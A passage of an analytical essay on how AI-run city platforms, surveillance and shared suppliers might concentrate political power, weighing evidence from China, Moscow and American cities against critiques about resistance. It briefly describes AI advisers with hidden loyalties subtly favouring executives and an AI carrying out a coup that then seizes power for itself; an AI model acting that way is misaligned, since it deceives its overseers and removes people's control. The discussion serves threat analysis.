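The evidence for the early part of this argument is fairly good. Facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures, and Moscow's police detained people in the metro on their way to demonstrations. Xu's study of Chinese counties comes closest to showing the whole mechanism, because police surveillance there seems to have replaced some welfare spending. If that estimate is right, local governments spent less on welfare because they needed less public goodwill, even with surveillance technology from some twenty years ago that now looks primitive.

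A few detentions can keep a protest from growing. In a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose 100 residents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 goes out alone, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are in the street. But if police stop the person with a threshold of 1 at a station, the protest stays at one person, because everyone else needs at least two others to have joined.

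Prediction also has limits in this model. If the most cautious resident, whose threshold was 99, loses patience and becomes willing to join a single protester, all 99 people whom the police didn't stop will come out. Police would need to know the threshold of everyone in the city, including people who have never protested and may not know their own. Moscow's cameras are good at finding people already on a list, which is a much easier task. The claim that AI could prevent nearly all protest is therefore still a large inference.

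### Many cities under one supplier or ministry

Power concentrated in one city can extend to a country or the world only if something connects the cities. The candidates are a supplier that serves many of them and a national government that sets their rules.

Flock's network showed that one supplier's settings can affect many places. If suppliers also provide the AI agents that advise mayors and dispatch staff, one company's update could change the way many cities are run. The hidden loyalties Hadshar describes would be especially hard to detect in city systems, because a small city could hardly audit an advanced model. Nobody has found such a loyalty in a city system.

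China's housing ministry runs standard "city check-ups", which assess housing, neighbourhoods and districts. According to the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times*, 297 larger cities and 152 county-level ones carried them out in 2025, and the ministry told every city to do so in 2026. Under the policy, a city may not carry out renewal work without a check-up first. This requirement gives the ministry influence over local building plans without any control of a city's equipment. But the newspaper also reports that data silos persist and that the check-ups often have little connection to renewal decisions.

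The ministry is also promoting a common form of organisation. Huanqiu's *住房城乡建设部:2026年城市更新和房地产这样干* reports that, in its plans for 2026, the ministry wants cities to make good use of "one committee, one office, one platform" in city management. Qiushi (2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, published a speech on cities that stresses the Party's "comprehensive leadership over urban work".

Both phrases suggest a high degree of central control, but the Party had authority over Chinese cities long before it had city brains, and Beijing could already replace a mayor. Standard platforms mostly add information that helps Beijing judge when to replace one.

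Attempts to protect cities from one centre of power can strengthen another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, Texas's order against funding Flock's cameras used the state's power over its cities to limit the company's reach. Even residents who welcomed the order now depend more on who runs the state.

### Observed steps and inferred ones

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe permanent disempowerment as a series of steps. People transfer important authority to AI-run processes, gradually lose their own ability to act, and finally have no realistic way to restore it. Each step needs separate evidence, and delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Evidence from cities is strongest for the early steps.

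| Step | What cities and local governments have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes over administrative work | Fines, relief payments and case assessment | It will extend to rare decisions that need judgement |
| Governments need fewer people to act | Remote flood gates; less police hiring after Chinese forces bought facial recognition | Officials will listen less to residents |
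| Preventing protest becomes cheaper | Detentions in Moscow; less unrest in China | A state could prevent nearly all protest |
| Governments offer people less | Slower growth in welfare spending in some Chinese counties | Elected governments would do the same |
| Many cities share one system | Flock's searches; copies of Alibaba's platform | One body could direct the services of all of them |
| People can't regain their influence | No clear case | The whole step |

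The last row is empty partly because nobody can tell within a few years whether something is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that dependence on a system can make it too hard to switch off. Cities show a mild form of this, since the cameras that residents got rid of were ones their cities could do without.

### Armies, computing power and wealth

Control of city services may matter little compared with other sources of power. The people who run a city's control room can't stop an army from taking it. A company with the best AI and most of the world's computing power could influence governments directly and would have little need to control services such as traffic lights.

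Hadshar's scenario supports this view, because city platforms play no part in it. In the scenario, an American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and its systems rapidly improve themselves. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and by 2035 executives are steering a national council through AI advisers that subtly favour their interests. Hadshar also says that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. City platforms mostly use AI at or below today's level.

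City platforms might add only a little to the risk of extreme concentration of power, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some group gains an overwhelming lead in AI, and that such a group would overcome public resistance 60 per cent of the time. The chance of extreme concentration is then 6 per cent. If city platforms raised the 60 per cent to 65, the total would be 6.5 per cent. Removing every platform would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while halving the chance of an overwhelming lead would lower it by more than 3 points.

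Platforms could also be a symptom of power becoming concentrated. Liberal Currents' *Governing by Algorithm* treats smart cities as a new stage in an old tension between democratic responsiveness and executives who govern through technical expertise. A government already moving towards rule by such executives might buy a platform, weaken its council and cut its staff for the same reason.

Some people who work with city governments expect AI to do residents more good than harm. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Local governments could deploy AI for good. Here's how*, by two specialists in urban innovation, argues that AI agents could help cities keep their side of the social contract. This is quite possible, and a city that answers complaints in a minute may well be more responsive than one that takes a month. But Kulveit and colleagues would ask what happens to residents' influence when they want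 something the city doesn't want to give them.

Cities probably matter little to who first gains extreme power. They could matter more to whether that power lasts, because large protests happen in cities and a new ruler would have to keep order there. Independent local governments can also obstruct a takeover. But when Mountain View tried to keep its cameras out of immigration enforcement, the camera network made its refusal ineffective. A country is harder to take over if hundreds of local governments can effectively refuse to cooperate than if a single company or ministry can bypass them all.

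### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out people's reactions. According to Jedlička, feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička points to strikes over AI in the creative industries as an early sign of similar resistance.

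Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because countries have different laws, economies and politics. The "social singularity" in the title is the point when people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how AI develops, possibly before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and coordinate to resist. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the politicians who might stop them. This gives a reason resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that they say little about how a conflict would go.

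City evidence supports much of the criticism. Hundreds of American local governments dropped their plate readers, and each departure made the network a little less useful to the rest, which is the kind of feedback that Jedlička finds missing. Online complaints were enough to end Suzhou's "civilisation code". Outcomes also differed between cities under the same national government, as with the health codes in Wuxi and Shanghai. Some of the most effective resistance came from inside government and involved no protest. Indian police, for example, never got round to connecting their surveillance system.

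In other places, the evidence supports the gradual scenarios. Most of Flock's customers stayed. San Diego's police got a more capable network three years after the first one closed. In Moscow, people sued over the detentions, but the police kept using the cameras, and for more purposes. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also accepts that power could concentrate gradually for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted the process, as one would expect from Granovetter's thresholds.

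The successful resistance relied heavily on things that gradual disempowerment would take away. Opponents in San Diego needed council members who feared losing votes, journalists to report the abuses, and campaigners with time and money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that people who earn less will fund fewer independent media outlets, think tanks and universities, which makes political resistance harder. Today's victories are therefore good evidence that people resist while they have these resources, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI has replaced most of their work.

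If supporters of the hypothesis discount every successful act of resistance because the important losses haven't happened yet, hardly anything a city does now could count as evidence against it. To make it testable, they would need to say how much harder resistance should already have become in the places that have automated the most.

### Whether some concentration would make AI safer

Hadshar's profile gives several reasons why a world with fewer centres of power might be safer in certain respects. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race and could take more time over safety. If one country held all the power, the great powers couldn't go to war with each other. If fewer people had access to the most capable AI, fewer could use it to make biological weapons.

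Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce these risks without a near-monopoly on power. Trying to gain one might itself be very dangerous, because rivals who expected to lose everything would take bigger gambles. Some measures, such as auditing an AI system for hidden loyalties, make it harder for either a person or a misaligned AI to take over. She is unsure whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other risks overall.

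A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, adds that a person who used AI to seize power would make it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily use people to keep it in check because they would be using AI to avoid relying on people.

The safety benefits come from limiting who can build or use the most dangerous AI, which doesn't require concentrating power within cities. A country could impose those limits while every water company kept control of its own valves. One well-guarded platform may be easier to defend against hackers than six neglected ones, but a city could get most of that benefit by having its agencies share a security team while each agency's permissions stay the same.
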